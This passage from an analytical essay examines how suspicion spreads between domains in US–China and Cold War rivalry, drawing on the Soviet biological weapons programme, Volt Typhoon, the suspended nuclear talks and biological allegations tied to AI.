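Americans in the survey evidently carried some judgements, but not others, across domains. The experiment can't show why. Some respondents may have reasoned that a state that breaks its word on weapons will also cheat on tariffs, which is spillover. Others may have wanted to punish the state by withholding a trade deal. Respondents were also told as fact that the partner had broken its promises, whereas an official looking at a data centre or a laboratory has to work out whether there is anything to condemn.

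### Cooperation between enemies

Suspicion does not always spread from one domain to another. Despite their rivalry, the United States and the Soviet Union both worked through the World Health Organization to eradicate smallpox, in a campaign that the Soviet Union proposed in 1958 and that succeeded in the late 1970s. In May 1972 President Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, which Soviet supply ships used. He still went to Moscow, where less than three weeks later he signed two agreements limiting missiles and missile defences.

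These cases show that governments can keep one issue separate from their other disputes. This seems easiest when cooperation benefits a country regardless of its rival's intentions, or when the country can check what its rival is doing. Eradicating smallpox protected Americans whatever the Soviet Union's aims in Europe were. The missile agreements needed more trust, but each side could photograph the other's silos from space, so neither had to rely on its general opinion of the other.

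Direct evidence can almost cancel a spillover. If inspectors visit the virus laboratory in the example and find nothing, the three analysts' suspicions fall from 18.5, 25.8 and 39.8 per cent to roughly 2, 3 and 6 per cent, assuming that the inspectors would miss a weapons programme one time in ten and never raise a false alarm. The analysts still disagree about AI as much as before, but this now has little effect on how they judge the laboratory. Without inspectors, as under the BWC, each analyst has to rely on their opinion of the state that owns the laboratory.

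Suspicion can also spread from one domain to another. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter told a television interviewer that it had changed his view of the Soviet Union's ultimate goals more than anything else it had done while he was in office. He then asked the Senate to put off its vote on SALT II, a new treaty limiting nuclear weapons. The treaty was already in trouble there, so the invasion may only have ended its remaining chances. Suspicion did not destroy arms control, however, as both governments broadly kept to the treaty's limits for several years.

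The United States and China have also kept some talks separate from their wider rivalry. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since 2019, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Xiao writes that unofficial talks have covered loss of control over AI, AI-enabled hacking and the use of AI in biology, and have continued as relations worsened. Such talks are a much weaker achievement than a missile treaty, because they don't require either country to give anything up.

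### Cyber intrusions and Taiwan

American officials publicly blamed China in 2024 for a hacking campaign called Volt Typhoon, which had reached the computer networks of ports, water utilities and airports. According to the Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *WSJ Says China 'Acknowledged Its Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks'*, the officials believed Beijing wanted a foothold from which its army could quickly do damage.

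That December, officials from the two governments met in secret in Geneva. *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the Journal's report that the Chinese delegation linked the intrusions to growing American support for Taiwan. The remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but most of the Americans present took them as a tacit admission and a warning. The trade publication SecurityWeek adds that the Americans concluded the hacking was meant to scare off the United States. The account rests on unnamed sources, and China's foreign ministry rejected it.

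If American officials understood the intrusions correctly, Beijing was practising cross-domain deterrence, threatening harm to American infrastructure to keep the United States out of a conflict over Taiwan. Chinese officials could have done this without changing their minds about anything. Any spillover of suspicion would have happened in Washington, where officials had to decide what to infer from the intrusions about China in general.

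China's intrusions into American port systems are good evidence that Beijing is preparing for a possible war over Taiwan, but probably weaker evidence of what it wants elsewhere. A China bent on dominating Asia would want the power to disrupt American ports in a war. So would a China that cared only about Taiwan, which its government calls an internal affair, and that feared American intervention there. Both kinds of state would be quite likely to carry out such intrusions.

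Even when suspicion does not spread through beliefs about a rival's character, it can spread through beliefs about its plans. An official who thinks Beijing is preparing to fight over Taiwan has reason to worry about anything that would help it win, including AI models that find software flaws. That official has much less reason to worry about a virus laboratory, because a contagious disease would be a poor weapon against an island that Beijing hopes to govern and that lies close to China's coast.

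American support for Taiwan is also hard for Beijing to interpret. The United States would sell the island arms if it only wanted to prevent a war, but also if it wanted to use Taiwan to hold China down. A Chinese analyst who treats each sale as fresh proof of the second aim is assuming that a country seeking only security would rarely make such sales.

AI could make these judgements harder. Xiao warns that powers that already distrust each other could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for deliberate escalation, and that governments may increasingly see system failures as hostile acts. Suppose criminals use a downloadable Chinese model to shut down an American water utility that Volt Typhoon had once entered. Given the record, officials would reasonably suspect Beijing first, and they might have only hours to find out that they were wrong.

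### The suspended nuclear talks

Chinese and American officials discussed nuclear arms control in Washington in November 2023. On 17 July 2024, Beijing announced that it would hold off on a second round. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, the Chinese Foreign Ministry blamed continued US arms sales to Taiwan and US actions that it said had severely damaged China's "core interests and the mutual trust between China and the US". It said talks could continue if Washington respected those interests and created the necessary conditions.

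Most of this is the language of linkage, which sets out a grievance, a penalty and a condition for lifting the penalty. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four arms packages for Taiwan, worth just over $1 billion in all, that Washington had approved since the November meeting, and $2 billion that Congress had set aside in April to finance Taiwanese purchases. The State Department also understood the decision as linkage. Its spokesman complained that China was following Russia in claiming that arms control could not proceed while there were other disputes with the United States (AFP, *US regrets China decision to suspend arms talks*, 2024).

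The phrase about mutual trust could also cover disputes in other domains. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, argues that it referred to much more than Taiwan. The United States had defined China as a strategic competitor, imposed tariffs, disparaged scientific cooperation and restricted Chinese access to important technologies. At unofficial nuclear talks in Shanghai a few months before the suspension, a longtime Chinese participant said he had "lost heart". He thought the United States had finished mobilising its society against China and the chance to avoid an arms race had gone.

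If Chinese leaders shared this view, American technology policy helped persuade them that nuclear talks were pointless, which would be spillover from something close to the AI rivalry. Kulacki thinks the experts' opinions very likely reached senior officials and affected the decision. That is plausible, but no outsider has seen what those officials read. In Global Times' *US 'shifts blame' after damaging political atmosphere for arms control talks* (2024), Chinese analysts likewise said that Washington was still trying to contain China's development. But Global Times is state-run, so it could be expected to defend the decision.

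A more mundane explanation is that Beijing had never much wanted the talks. It had traditionally refused to negotiate until the United States and Russia made deep cuts in their own arsenals. By Kulacki's account, the Americans came to the November meeting hoping to learn more about China's nuclear forces, and a senior official complained afterwards of learning nothing new. Beijing attended that meeting even though Washington was already arming Taiwan and, in August 2023, had offered for the first time to finance an arms transfer itself. The later sales may have given Beijing a publicly acceptable reason to stop talks it found unrewarding.

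Beijing's conduct in other talks counts against a general collapse of trust. China held its first official dialogue on AI with the United States in May 2024, suspended the nuclear talks in July, and in November President Xi agreed with President Biden that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. A government convinced that American promises on strategic weapons were worthless would have had little reason to make that agreement. This pattern fits linkage or simple reluctance better than spillover, though the agreement required very little of either side and included no inspections.

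The suspension eventually ended, and during 2026 the two governments met quietly to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing. By October the Trump administration was pressing for each country to visit the other's nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie, 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*). On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Xi's statement, released beforehand, left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia cut their arsenals first.

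The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) mentions no American concession on Taiwan. If there was none, Beijing's condition was more flexible than it had sounded in 2024. The three presidents set out no steps for limiting weapons, so the proposed site visits would be a harder test. A government that wanted only a bargaining chip could trade access to its sites for something else, but one that had come to distrust American motives in general might see the visitors as spies.

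## The Soviet biological weapons programme as a test case

The BWC has never provided for site visits like those Washington proposed for nuclear weapons in 2026. The best-documented case of two rivals judging each other's biological research without such visits comes from the Cold War. In 1969 the United States publicly gave up its biological weapons. Within about two years the Soviet Union secretly decided to build the largest biological weapons programme in history, and many of its staff were told that they were only keeping up with the Americans.

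### The American renunciation

When Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, no administration had reviewed American policy on biological weapons for over 15 years. His defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review, and Nixon announced the result on 25 November in his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969). He renounced every method of biological warfare and warned that biological weapons might cause global epidemics. Over the next three years the United States destroyed its stocks and began converting its laboratories, while American and foreign reporters watched.

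The statement confined American research to defensive measures such as immunisation. A top-secret order of the same day, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), set the same limit but added that this limit "does not preclude research into those offensive aspects" that officials needed to understand to plan defences. The exception was reasonable, but a Soviet spy who obtained the order would have had written proof that the public statement was incomplete.

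The drafters knew that this line was hard to draw. Officials preparing the decision had asked that autumn for a clearer distinction between offensive and defensive research, according to summaries of declassified papers in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

### A treaty without inspectors

Earlier disarmament talks had treated chemical and biological weapons together. In 1969 Britain proposed a separate ban on biological warfare, which the Soviet Union opposed until 1971. That August the United States and the Soviet Union presented separate but identical draft treaties, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The General Assembly approved the text in December by 110 votes to none, with one abstention, according to the legal scholar Tuzmukhamedov. Governments began signing it in April 1972.

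Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, told Congress that the superpowers had removed on-site verification and a ban on research from the British draft treaty. It is less clear how much inspection they gave up, because the British draft proposed a way to investigate complaints, which is much weaker than routine visits. Feakes (2023), in *Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, quotes an official record according to which members had understood from the start that the treaty would rest on "national rather than on international means of verification".

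Moscow would not accept international verification, and Washington and London wanted Moscow in the treaty. The Americans could easily give way on verification because they had already decided to disarm regardless of what other countries did. Nixon had said that this would not leave the country open to surprise, since its intelligence agencies would keep watching. But *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) of the standard history of the subject, quotes that book as calling American intelligence about the Soviet programme in the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value".

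If the Soviet government really feared a hidden American programme, it had good reason to want inspectors in the United States. Its refusal of inspections counts against the idea that fear was its main motive, but not decisively, because it was hostile to foreign inspectors in most arms talks of the period.

### The decision in Moscow

The Soviet programme began in 1928, about 15 years before the United States had one. By the late 1960s it was doing so badly that, according to one of its scientists, Igor Domaradskij, the military command considered closing it.

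Instead, the Central Committee of the Communist Party approved a massive expansion. Leitenberg dates this to the very end of 1971, a few months after Soviet diplomats had presented their draft of the ban. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) gives only the range 1969 to 1971. By either account, the Soviet leadership decided to break the treaty before signing it. The programme grew to 40 or 50 sites and employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian organisation.

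### What Soviet officials believed about the Americans

Soviet suspicion was accurate at first. In August 1967, a secret decree reviewed the evidence of a large American chemical and biological weapons programme and called for Soviet preparations to match it. Raymond Garthoff, a former American intelligence analyst, found only a reference to the decree in the index of a closed archive, but the United States certainly had such a programme at the time.

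Soviet officials continued to believe after 1969 that the United States had a biological weapons programme, although this was no longer true. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a small team around former weapons buildings that the Americans were turning into cancer laboratories. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. The conversion had hardly begun, so the buildings looked much as the army had left them.

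A more thorough tour of the American sites might not have eased Soviet suspicions. The Soviet story, as Zilinskas describes it, was that the United States had closed its military laboratories and moved the work to universities and private companies. Anyone who believed this would have expected to see old weapons destroyed and buildings converted, so nothing the Americans did at those sites could count against the story.

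The standard history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) by Zilinskas and Leitenberg, is based partly on interviews with former scientists. All the interviewees who had worked in secret laboratories had attended briefings where the KGB, the Soviet security service, said the Americans were still developing biological weapons. Some saw the briefings as a crude appeal to patriotism. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, took the claim more seriously. In his memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), he wrote that an official visit to American sites in December 1991 convinced him the Americans had no such programme.

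Zilinskas has no doubt that the heads of Soviet intelligence could see from raw reports that the American programme had ended, but thinks they may not have passed this on. This is an inference. However, Leitenberg notes that Soviet agencies never found a hidden American programme between 1971 and 1992, and two decades of failed searches should have lowered suspicion if anyone was keeping track of them.

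Soviet officers also seem to have read American publications as though they were Soviet ones. In 1970 a US Army journal printed an article about hypothetical weapons that would harm some ethnic groups more than others. A Soviet military journal was unlikely to run such an article without official approval, so Zilinskas suspects that readers in Moscow took it for American policy. Abbe's review calls this error mirror imaging. Zilinskas also cites a 1977 article in which two retired Soviet generals accused the Pentagon of working on "genetic weapons", but it appeared too late to have influenced a decision made by 1971.

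### The American deception operation

American intelligence officers deliberately gave Moscow further grounds for suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. For more than a year after Nixon announced the end of the offensive biological weapons programme, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that it was continuing in secret. By Leitenberg's account, the National Security Council and the CIA learned of the operation only in early 1971, and it stopped by the middle of that year.

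Soviet officers had some reason to trust the agents more than speeches, because a secret passed on by a spy looks like what Jervis called an index, evidence too hard to fake. According to Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, one of the channels was Dmitri Polyakov, a general in Soviet military intelligence who was secretly working for the Americans. Garthoff asks whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever".

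The deception's effect is uncertain, and Leitenberg's statements about it differ. In a history quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), he and Zilinskas wrote that it "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax, and called it "a horrendous mistake". In 2014, Leitenberg told Congress that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both statements could be true, since the deception might have increased work on anthrax without causing the whole programme.

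His evidence for the second statement is at best suggestive. Central Committee documents from 1986 to 1992 never mention the deception, but officials working out how to hide the programme in 1986 had no reason to mention a spy's report from 1970. He also interviewed former officials and senior scientists, but it is unclear whether any of them took part in the decision. The false messages arrived while Moscow was considering the expansion, so they probably strengthened the case for it. But the programme was already four decades old and its supporters had other arguments, so the deception was probably not essential.

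### Scientists who needed a weapon

The most effective supporter was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. For a generation the agronomist Trofim Lysenko had persuaded Soviet leaders to suppress genetics, and Soviet biology had fallen far behind. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. A possibly apocryphal remark attributed to him says that nobody on the Central Committee would pay for ten new medicines, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly wrote to the Central Committee that the new biotechnology was vital to national defence.

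Some colleagues of General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, thought nuclear weapons had made biological ones pointless, and the American renunciation may have strengthened their argument. A secret American programme would have given Smirnov a counterargument. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably told the General Staff that Nixon had lied, a claim its officers would have found very hard to disprove.

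The expansion also had military motives. The General Staff believed that the United States was ahead in nuclear forces, and Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969. A secret weapon might bring an advantage in a war with either country. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, is quoted as telling the Politburo in 1971 that large military programmes would continue despite better relations with Washington, so that by the mid-1980s Moscow could return to "a much more aggressive foreign policy". If the quotation is accurate, it suggests expansionist aims more than fear, although Brezhnev may have been placating critics of better relations.

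The secrecy is also hard to reconcile with the view that the programme was a deterrent, because a government cannot deter an enemy with a weapon the enemy does not know about. The Soviet government could still have wanted the means to retaliate, but there is little surviving evidence on whether it did.

Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, find little evidence that the security dilemma explains past biological weapons programmes. They attribute the few large military programmes, including the Soviet one, mainly to internal politics, bureaucratic interests and perceptions of threat. In the Soviet case these causes are hard to separate. Ovchinnikov wanted laboratories and Smirnov wanted to save his programme, but both could cite the American threat because their superiors already found it believable. Had Soviet leaders trusted Nixon, the two men would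 have needed a better argument, though they might well have found one.

### How far to trust the sources

The programme's existence is not in serious doubt. President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, although Russia has since gone back to denying it. Internal documents that the National Security Archive published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show Soviet leaders debating the cover-up in the last years of the Cold War.

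The motives for the 1971 decision are far less certain. The Russian archives that might reveal them are closed. According to FAS, the standard history draws on interviews with about a dozen scientists from the programme and on dozens of other sources. The scientists mostly came from the programme's civilian half and lacked the clearance to know why their leaders had made the decision. The story of Ovchinnikov's letter comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, the first scientist from the programme to defect, who had heard about it from friends and had never read it. The history acknowledges that it could not settle why the Soviet Union wanted these weapons or whom it meant to use them against.

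Carus (2014), reviewing the book, called it the most detailed account yet but noted that historians still know almost nothing about what role the Soviet military intended for the weapons. He did not question its claim that biologists used the army's interest to win funding.

Witnesses may also distort their accounts to protect their reputations. A scientist who helped to break a treaty looks better if he believed that the Americans were breaking it too. Claims about how widely the staff believed the KGB briefings should therefore be treated with caution. The evidence that the briefings took place is more reliable, because many people remembered them, including some who were scornful of them.

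### Suspicion that was correct

Americans who suspected the Soviet Union of cheating were right. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Moscow blamed infected meat, an explanation some American scientists found plausible. Western governments learned much more when Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister about the programme as many as 15 times. Leitenberg writes that Soviet documents prove Gorbachev knew about the programme and repeatedly denied it.

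Each of Jervis's models fits part of this history. As in the spiral model, the United States made a real and visible sacrifice, and many people on the Soviet side did not believe it. But Ovchinnikov also wanted funding for his laboratories, which more American reassurance would not have provided, and a Western analyst who dismissed talk of Soviet cheating as Cold War paranoia would have been badly wrong. The Soviet leaders may have sincerely but wrongly suspected the Americans of running a secret programme like their own, but the Soviet programme still broke the treaty.

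### When defence looks like preparation for attack

The discovery of the Soviet programme gave American officials good reason to study what it had made. This revived the problem in Nixon's secret order, which is the biodefence version of the security dilemma. The more a government learns about biological weapons in order to protect its people, the more its research resembles a weapons programme.

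On 4 September 2001, *The New York Times* disclosed three secret American projects of this kind. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. The Pentagon had built a small germ production plant from commercially available equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same without attracting attention. The plant had made only harmless microbes. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a microbe that Russian scientists had modified, to find out whether an American vaccine would still work against it.

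The legal dispute over these projects was mostly about the bomb. The BWC lets members keep dangerous organisms for protective purposes, but a separate clause bans weapons and equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes" and makes no exception for defence. American officials maintained that a model built for testing was not designed for hostile purposes. Critics, some of them former officials, replied that a bomb is banned whatever its builder means to do with it. The text allows either reading, but under the official one a bomb's legality depends on a purpose that no outsider can see.

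If American intelligence had found Russia copying an American germ bomb and running a secret production plant, Washington would surely have doubted that the work was defensive, and it could have cited the Soviet programme as a precedent. According to Zilinskas, Soviet scientists did offensive and defensive work side by side, often in the same institutes, and some of the vaccines they developed were useful. Genuine vaccine research in a laboratory is therefore poor evidence that nobody there is working on weapons.

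Secrecy made the American projects look worse. The United States had left them out of the annual declarations that BWC members exchange to build confidence. In July 2001 it had also rejected a draft agreement that would have added compulsory declarations and visits to the treaty. The draft came out of a process that began with a special conference of BWC members in September 1994 (Dando and Whitby, 2025). Officials told the *Times* that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason for the rejection. Their concern was reasonable, since an enemy could exploit a published list of gaps in American defences. But visits could also have given other governments some evidence that the research was defensive, and could have given the United States a closer look at their research.

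Russia's three military biological institutes have also stayed closed to outsiders. In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) set up a working group to meet from 2023 to 2026. UNIDIR's *Verifying the BWC* describes this as the first formal discussion of verification under the treaty in 20 years. If the group's work led to inspections, inspectors would need to do more than confirm that a laboratory makes vaccines, because the Soviet institutes could have passed that test.

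## Biological suspicion between the United States and China, and its link to AI

Like the Cold War rivals, the United States and China cannot inspect each other's laboratories. Each accuses the other of serious misconduct in biology, as both did decades before they worried about AI.

### What Washington alleges

Every year the US State Department publishes its view of how well other countries keep their arms control promises. In the edition covering 2024, it made one complaint about China's past and another about China's recent research (U.S. State Department, 2025).

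The first is that China had an offensive biological weapons programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. China joined the BWC in 1984, so on this account it broke the treaty for several years. It reportedly made weapons from two toxins and from the organisms that cause four diseases. China has filed the treaty's yearly declarations since 1989 without mentioning such a programme. The State Department cannot tell whether China got rid of these weapons.

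The second complaint is that Chinese military medical institutions did research in 2024 that could have weapons uses. The State Department singled out military research on marine toxins, a subject missing from China's declarations. According to The Washington Times (2025), American intelligence agencies suspect that civilian research on preventing seafood poisoning is a cover for weapons work. That is possible, but China also has ordinary reasons to study these toxins because its people eat a lot of seafood.

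The State Department said that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes and are violating the treaty, but said only that China's activities raise "concerns". It gave few details that outsiders could check and noted that more information might be available in classified form. Readers therefore have to decide how much to trust American intelligence, which badly underestimated the Soviet programme.

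The State Department has also changed its wording. In the previous edition, quoted by The Washington Times (2024), it said that China "continued to engage" in activities with potential weapons applications. In 2025 it said that China "previously engaged" in them. This apparent retreat may mean very little, because the same entry describes Chinese military research from 2024 as a cause for concern.

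China rejects all of this. It says it has never had an active biological weapons programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) adds that China has always met its treaty obligations, regrets the failure of talks on adding inspections, and considers a verification mechanism the best way to build trust. Washington's rejection of the 2001 draft lends this argument some support.

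But in 2022 Chinese officials declined for the second year in a row to meet American officials about these concerns, The Washington Times (2022) reported. A government could support inspections either because it has nothing to hide or because it expects Washington to block them.

### What Beijing alleges

China's accusations go back to the Korean War. According to Leitenberg's *China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons* (2016), North Korea and China first accused the United States of germ warfare in 1951 and began a much larger campaign in February 1952. By March, the Chinese foreign minister, Zhou Enlai, was claiming that the Americans had sent 448 aircraft in less than a week to drop germ-carrying insects over north-east China.

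China and North Korea never claimed to have shot down a plane carrying biological weapons. They rejected repeated offers from the World Health Organization and the Red Cross to investigate on site, and invited organisations close to Moscow instead. In 1998 researchers published Soviet Central Committee documents that described the charges as fraudulent. Wu Zhili, who ran the Chinese army's health division during the Korean War, later wrote in a memoir that the affair was a "false alarm".

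Leitenberg believes the campaign was a deliberate fraud, not a false alarm. The documents support him, but some of the Chinese doctors and soldiers involved may still have been sincerely afraid. Japan had used biological weapons in China only a few years earlier. The United States had its own biological weapons programme and had protected the head of the Japanese programme, Shiro Ishii, from prosecution in return for his data.

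China has never withdrawn its charge that the United States used biological weapons. Leitenberg notes that a Chinese military historian who examined the Soviet documents went only from asserting the charge to writing that "we cannot deny" it. Chinese officials who grew up with the story may well believe it, even if the people who first spread it did not.

More recent accusations have centred on Fort Detrick, the US Army site in Maryland that once housed the American biological weapons programme and is now used for defensive research. Fortune (2022) reported that Chinese diplomats often pointed to it in 2021 when asked about the origin of Covid-19. In March 2022 Zhao Lijian, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, turned to laboratories in Ukraine and called on Washington to reveal which viruses they held, but he offered no evidence of wrongdoing.

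The dispute over the origin of Covid-19 intensified again in 2025. In January the CIA said the pandemic was more likely to have started in a Chinese laboratory than in nature, though it had "low confidence" in this judgment and considered both origins plausible, according to Shepparton News. On 18 April the White House launched a website blaming a laboratory leak, according to KSL's *China suggests COVID-19 originated in US in response to Trump allegation*. Beijing replied with a white paper on 30 April. *China releases white paper on Covid-19 prevention, control and origins tracing* (2025), a summary by China's National Health Commission, cites "substantial evidence" that the disease may have appeared in the United States earlier than in China.

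*Covid-19 Prevention, Control and Origins Tracing* (2025), the white paper from China's State Council Information Office, relies heavily on a 2021 study by 17 Chinese and 17 international experts. They judged a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely" and thought imported frozen food was a possible source. To support the frozen food theory, the white paper describes how Chinese scientists found live virus on the packaging of imported food in the port of Qingdao in autumn 2020, when the virus had already spread around the world. The discovery shows that packaging can carry the virus, but it provides very little evidence of how the virus reached Wuhan in 2019.

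Even proof of a laboratory accident would not show that anyone had been making a weapon, and the State Department left Covid-19 out of its 2025 findings on China. But each government has spent years telling its citizens that the other's laboratories may have caused a catastrophe, and neither has produced evidence that the other accepts.

### Three explanations for China's biotechnology

Biberman, in *US-China Rivalry in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology*, tried to go beyond accusations by testing three explanations for China's investment in biotechnology. China's aims might be entirely peaceful, such as better medicine and more food. They might be both peaceful and defensive, perhaps because Beijing fears that the United States will turn biotechnology into weapons. Or they might also be offensive, perhaps to dominate the Indo-Pacific. Biberman treated the peaceful explanation as the default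 and required the strongest evidence for the offensive one. The study examined what Chinese officials had written and what Chinese laboratories can do, and searched for a "smoking gun".

Chinese military writings on biology look alarming at first sight. The 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook, does not mention biotechnology. The 2017 edition has a section on biology as a domain of military struggle, and the 2020 edition lists possible uses that include "specific ethnic genetic attacks". In 2017 Zhang Shibo, then president of China's National Defense University, wrote that modern biotechnology was showing signs of offensive capability.

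An army textbook may describe a weapon because the army wants it or because the army fears it. Soviet readers probably misread the US Army journal's 1970 article on ethnic weapons as a sign that the army wanted them. At least one of the Chinese writers was reacting to the United States. In 2015, He Fuchu, then head of the Academy of Military Medical Sciences, called biotechnology a new "strategic commanding height" after noticing that the Pentagon's research agency had opened a biotechnology office.

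China's abilities are easier to establish. By 2020 the government held genetic data on up to 140 million people. The genetics company BGI has worked with the Chinese military, partly on hearing loss and altitude sickness in soldiers, and the army's main hospital has hosted many Chinese gene-editing trials. In 2023 an Australian think tank ranked nine Chinese institutions among the world's top ten in synthetic biology, which means redesigning organisms to give them new abilities. The ranking counts widely cited research papers, so it is evidence of scientific strength but not of weapons work. Some of the most impressive Chinese work came from an international project, started at an American university, to build the genome of yeast.

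Biberman cites as possibly conclusive evidence the 2022 testimony of Steven Quay, the head of an American drug company, to a Senate subcommittee. Quay had examined genetic data that the Wuhan Institute of Virology published from its first Covid-19 patients. The data contained traces of 20 things that did not belong in a human sample. The institute's published research accounted for 19 of them, and Quay took the last as a sign of unpublished and dangerously careless work on another deadly virus.

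Even if Quay is right, careless research is not a weapons programme, and Biberman does not treat it as one. Biberman compares the research to the work of He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who was imprisoned for creating the first gene-edited babies. Both cases suggest a willingness to take serious risks with public health, but the motive could have been scientific ambition.

Biberman concluded that public information is too thin to settle Beijing's intentions. More information of the same kind might not help much, because a China with offensive aims would also have peaceful and defensive programmes, so finding another vaccine laboratory cannot rule out an offensive one. The defensive explanation is also ambiguous. The BWC allows research on protection but bans stockpiles kept for retaliation, which their owner might sincerely call defensive. Only evidence that an innocent programme would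 rarely produce, such as munitions or troops training to use them, could tell the three explanations apart.

Biberman is more confident about the danger of an accident. Two countries racing to outdo each other in biology may cut corners on safety, whatever their intentions.

### AI speeds up biology

Some analysts fear that the AI rivalry will deepen this suspicion and could lead to a biological arms race. Their argument starts from the premise that AI speeds up biology, as Biberman claims, and there is good civilian evidence for it. In 2022 Chinese scientists used machine learning to improve a gene-editing tool, and in 2024 researchers in California announced a model that could design new ones. China's enormous store of genetic data should help it in this field even if its AI models are not the best.

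There is much less evidence that AI helps states make weapons. Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, quote researchers at the University of Cambridge who think that AI could help with design but that every programme must still test its work in the physical world, where progress is slow. Others argue that the need for practical know-how is a weaker barrier than people assume. When Cross and Carus wrote in October 2025, studies of AI misuse consisted mainly of expert panels, workshops and exercises that tested a model's answers. They knew of no public information on whether anyone had tried those answers in practice.

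The State Department wrote in its 2025 findings that China "probably is capable" of using publicly available AI tools to advance work related to biological weapons. This is a very weak claim, because almost any country with competent biologists could probably do the same, and being able to use a tool is different from using it. Soon after the report's release, The Washington Times turned this guess about capability into a claim about use, without any new evidence. It wrote that China's military "is using artificial intelligence as part of the effort", and quoted the State Department's wording only later in the article.

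### Medical and military research look alike

The best-supported claim is that outsiders cannot tell medical research from weapons research. Governments have run into this problem repeatedly, as with the Soviet vaccine institutes and the CIA's model germ bomb. Tristan Volpe and Jane Vaynman placed AI in the "dead zone" for arms control, and Volpe puts biotechnology there too, for the same reasons.

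AI may make the problem worse. A commentary from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, argues that a treaty against weapons works poorly when the weapon has become a "workflow" of data, design tools and experiments rather than an object. An inspector can look for a storage tank, but would find it much harder to establish why someone had run a particular design program, especially if a drug company might have run the same one.

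However, civilian and military work resemble each other more in research than in building an arsenal. Cross and Carus point out that a large military programme also needs special munitions, dedicated units, exercises and written doctrine, all of which spies and satellites have some chance of finding. China could hide a small research project far more easily than it could hide preparations to use biological weapons in a major war.

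### A state behind in AI might want another deterrent

If Chinese leaders came to believe that AI would soon let the United States find their missile submarines and stop their missiles, they might look for a means of retaliation that is harder to find with AI. Biological weapons could be one option, because they need no silos or submarines.

Some evidence supports the first half of this story. A Chinese white paper on arms control, posted by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in November 2025, lists missile defence and military AI among the developments changing the balance between offence and defence. The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* says that biotechnology could have "deterrent effects". The most direct claim comes from the BioThreats Initiative, a group quoted in The Washington Times as saying that biological weapons are part of the Chinese Communist Party's "standard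 order of battle" within a strategy for fighting a stronger enemy. The group drew on open Chinese sources, and its claim is hard to reconcile with Biberman's conclusion that such sources do not reveal Beijing's intentions.

But none of this shows that a Chinese leader has turned to biological weapons because China lags in AI. This link is a hypothesis, and there are several reasons to doubt it. A secret biological weapon would not deter anyone, and announcing one would mean admitting to a breach of the BWC. China can also respond to better missile defences by building more nuclear weapons, as it has been doing for years. Its lag in AI was only a matter of months in 2026, and it appears to be ahead in parts of biology.

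The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme although it already had thousands of nuclear weapons. Its generals believed they were behind in the nuclear competition, and they may have supported the expansion partly for that reason. A government can evidently want biological weapons without having worked out how they would deter anyone.

### Each side assumes the worst

The two governments' public statements do not go as far as the last step of the argument, in which each assumes that the other's laboratories serve a weapons programme. At a United Nations debate in October 2025, the United States (2025) expressed concern that "some countries" were pursuing biological weapons but did not name China. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*, Shen (2025) called for inspections and did not accuse the United States of anything. Diplomats' statements are often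 more polite than their governments' private assessments, but neither government was trying to persuade the world that the other had a biological arsenal.

American suspicion of Chinese biology is also much older than the AI rivalry. The State Department has raised questions about China in these reports since 1993. If fear of Chinese AI were spreading to biology, the department's findings might have become harsher after 2022, when Washington restricted chip sales and OpenAI released ChatGPT. The department did add the marine toxins in 2024 and the sentence about AI in 2025, but it still did not accuse China of having a current weapons programme. But officials negotiate the wording of these reports, so their private opinions could have changed more than the text did.

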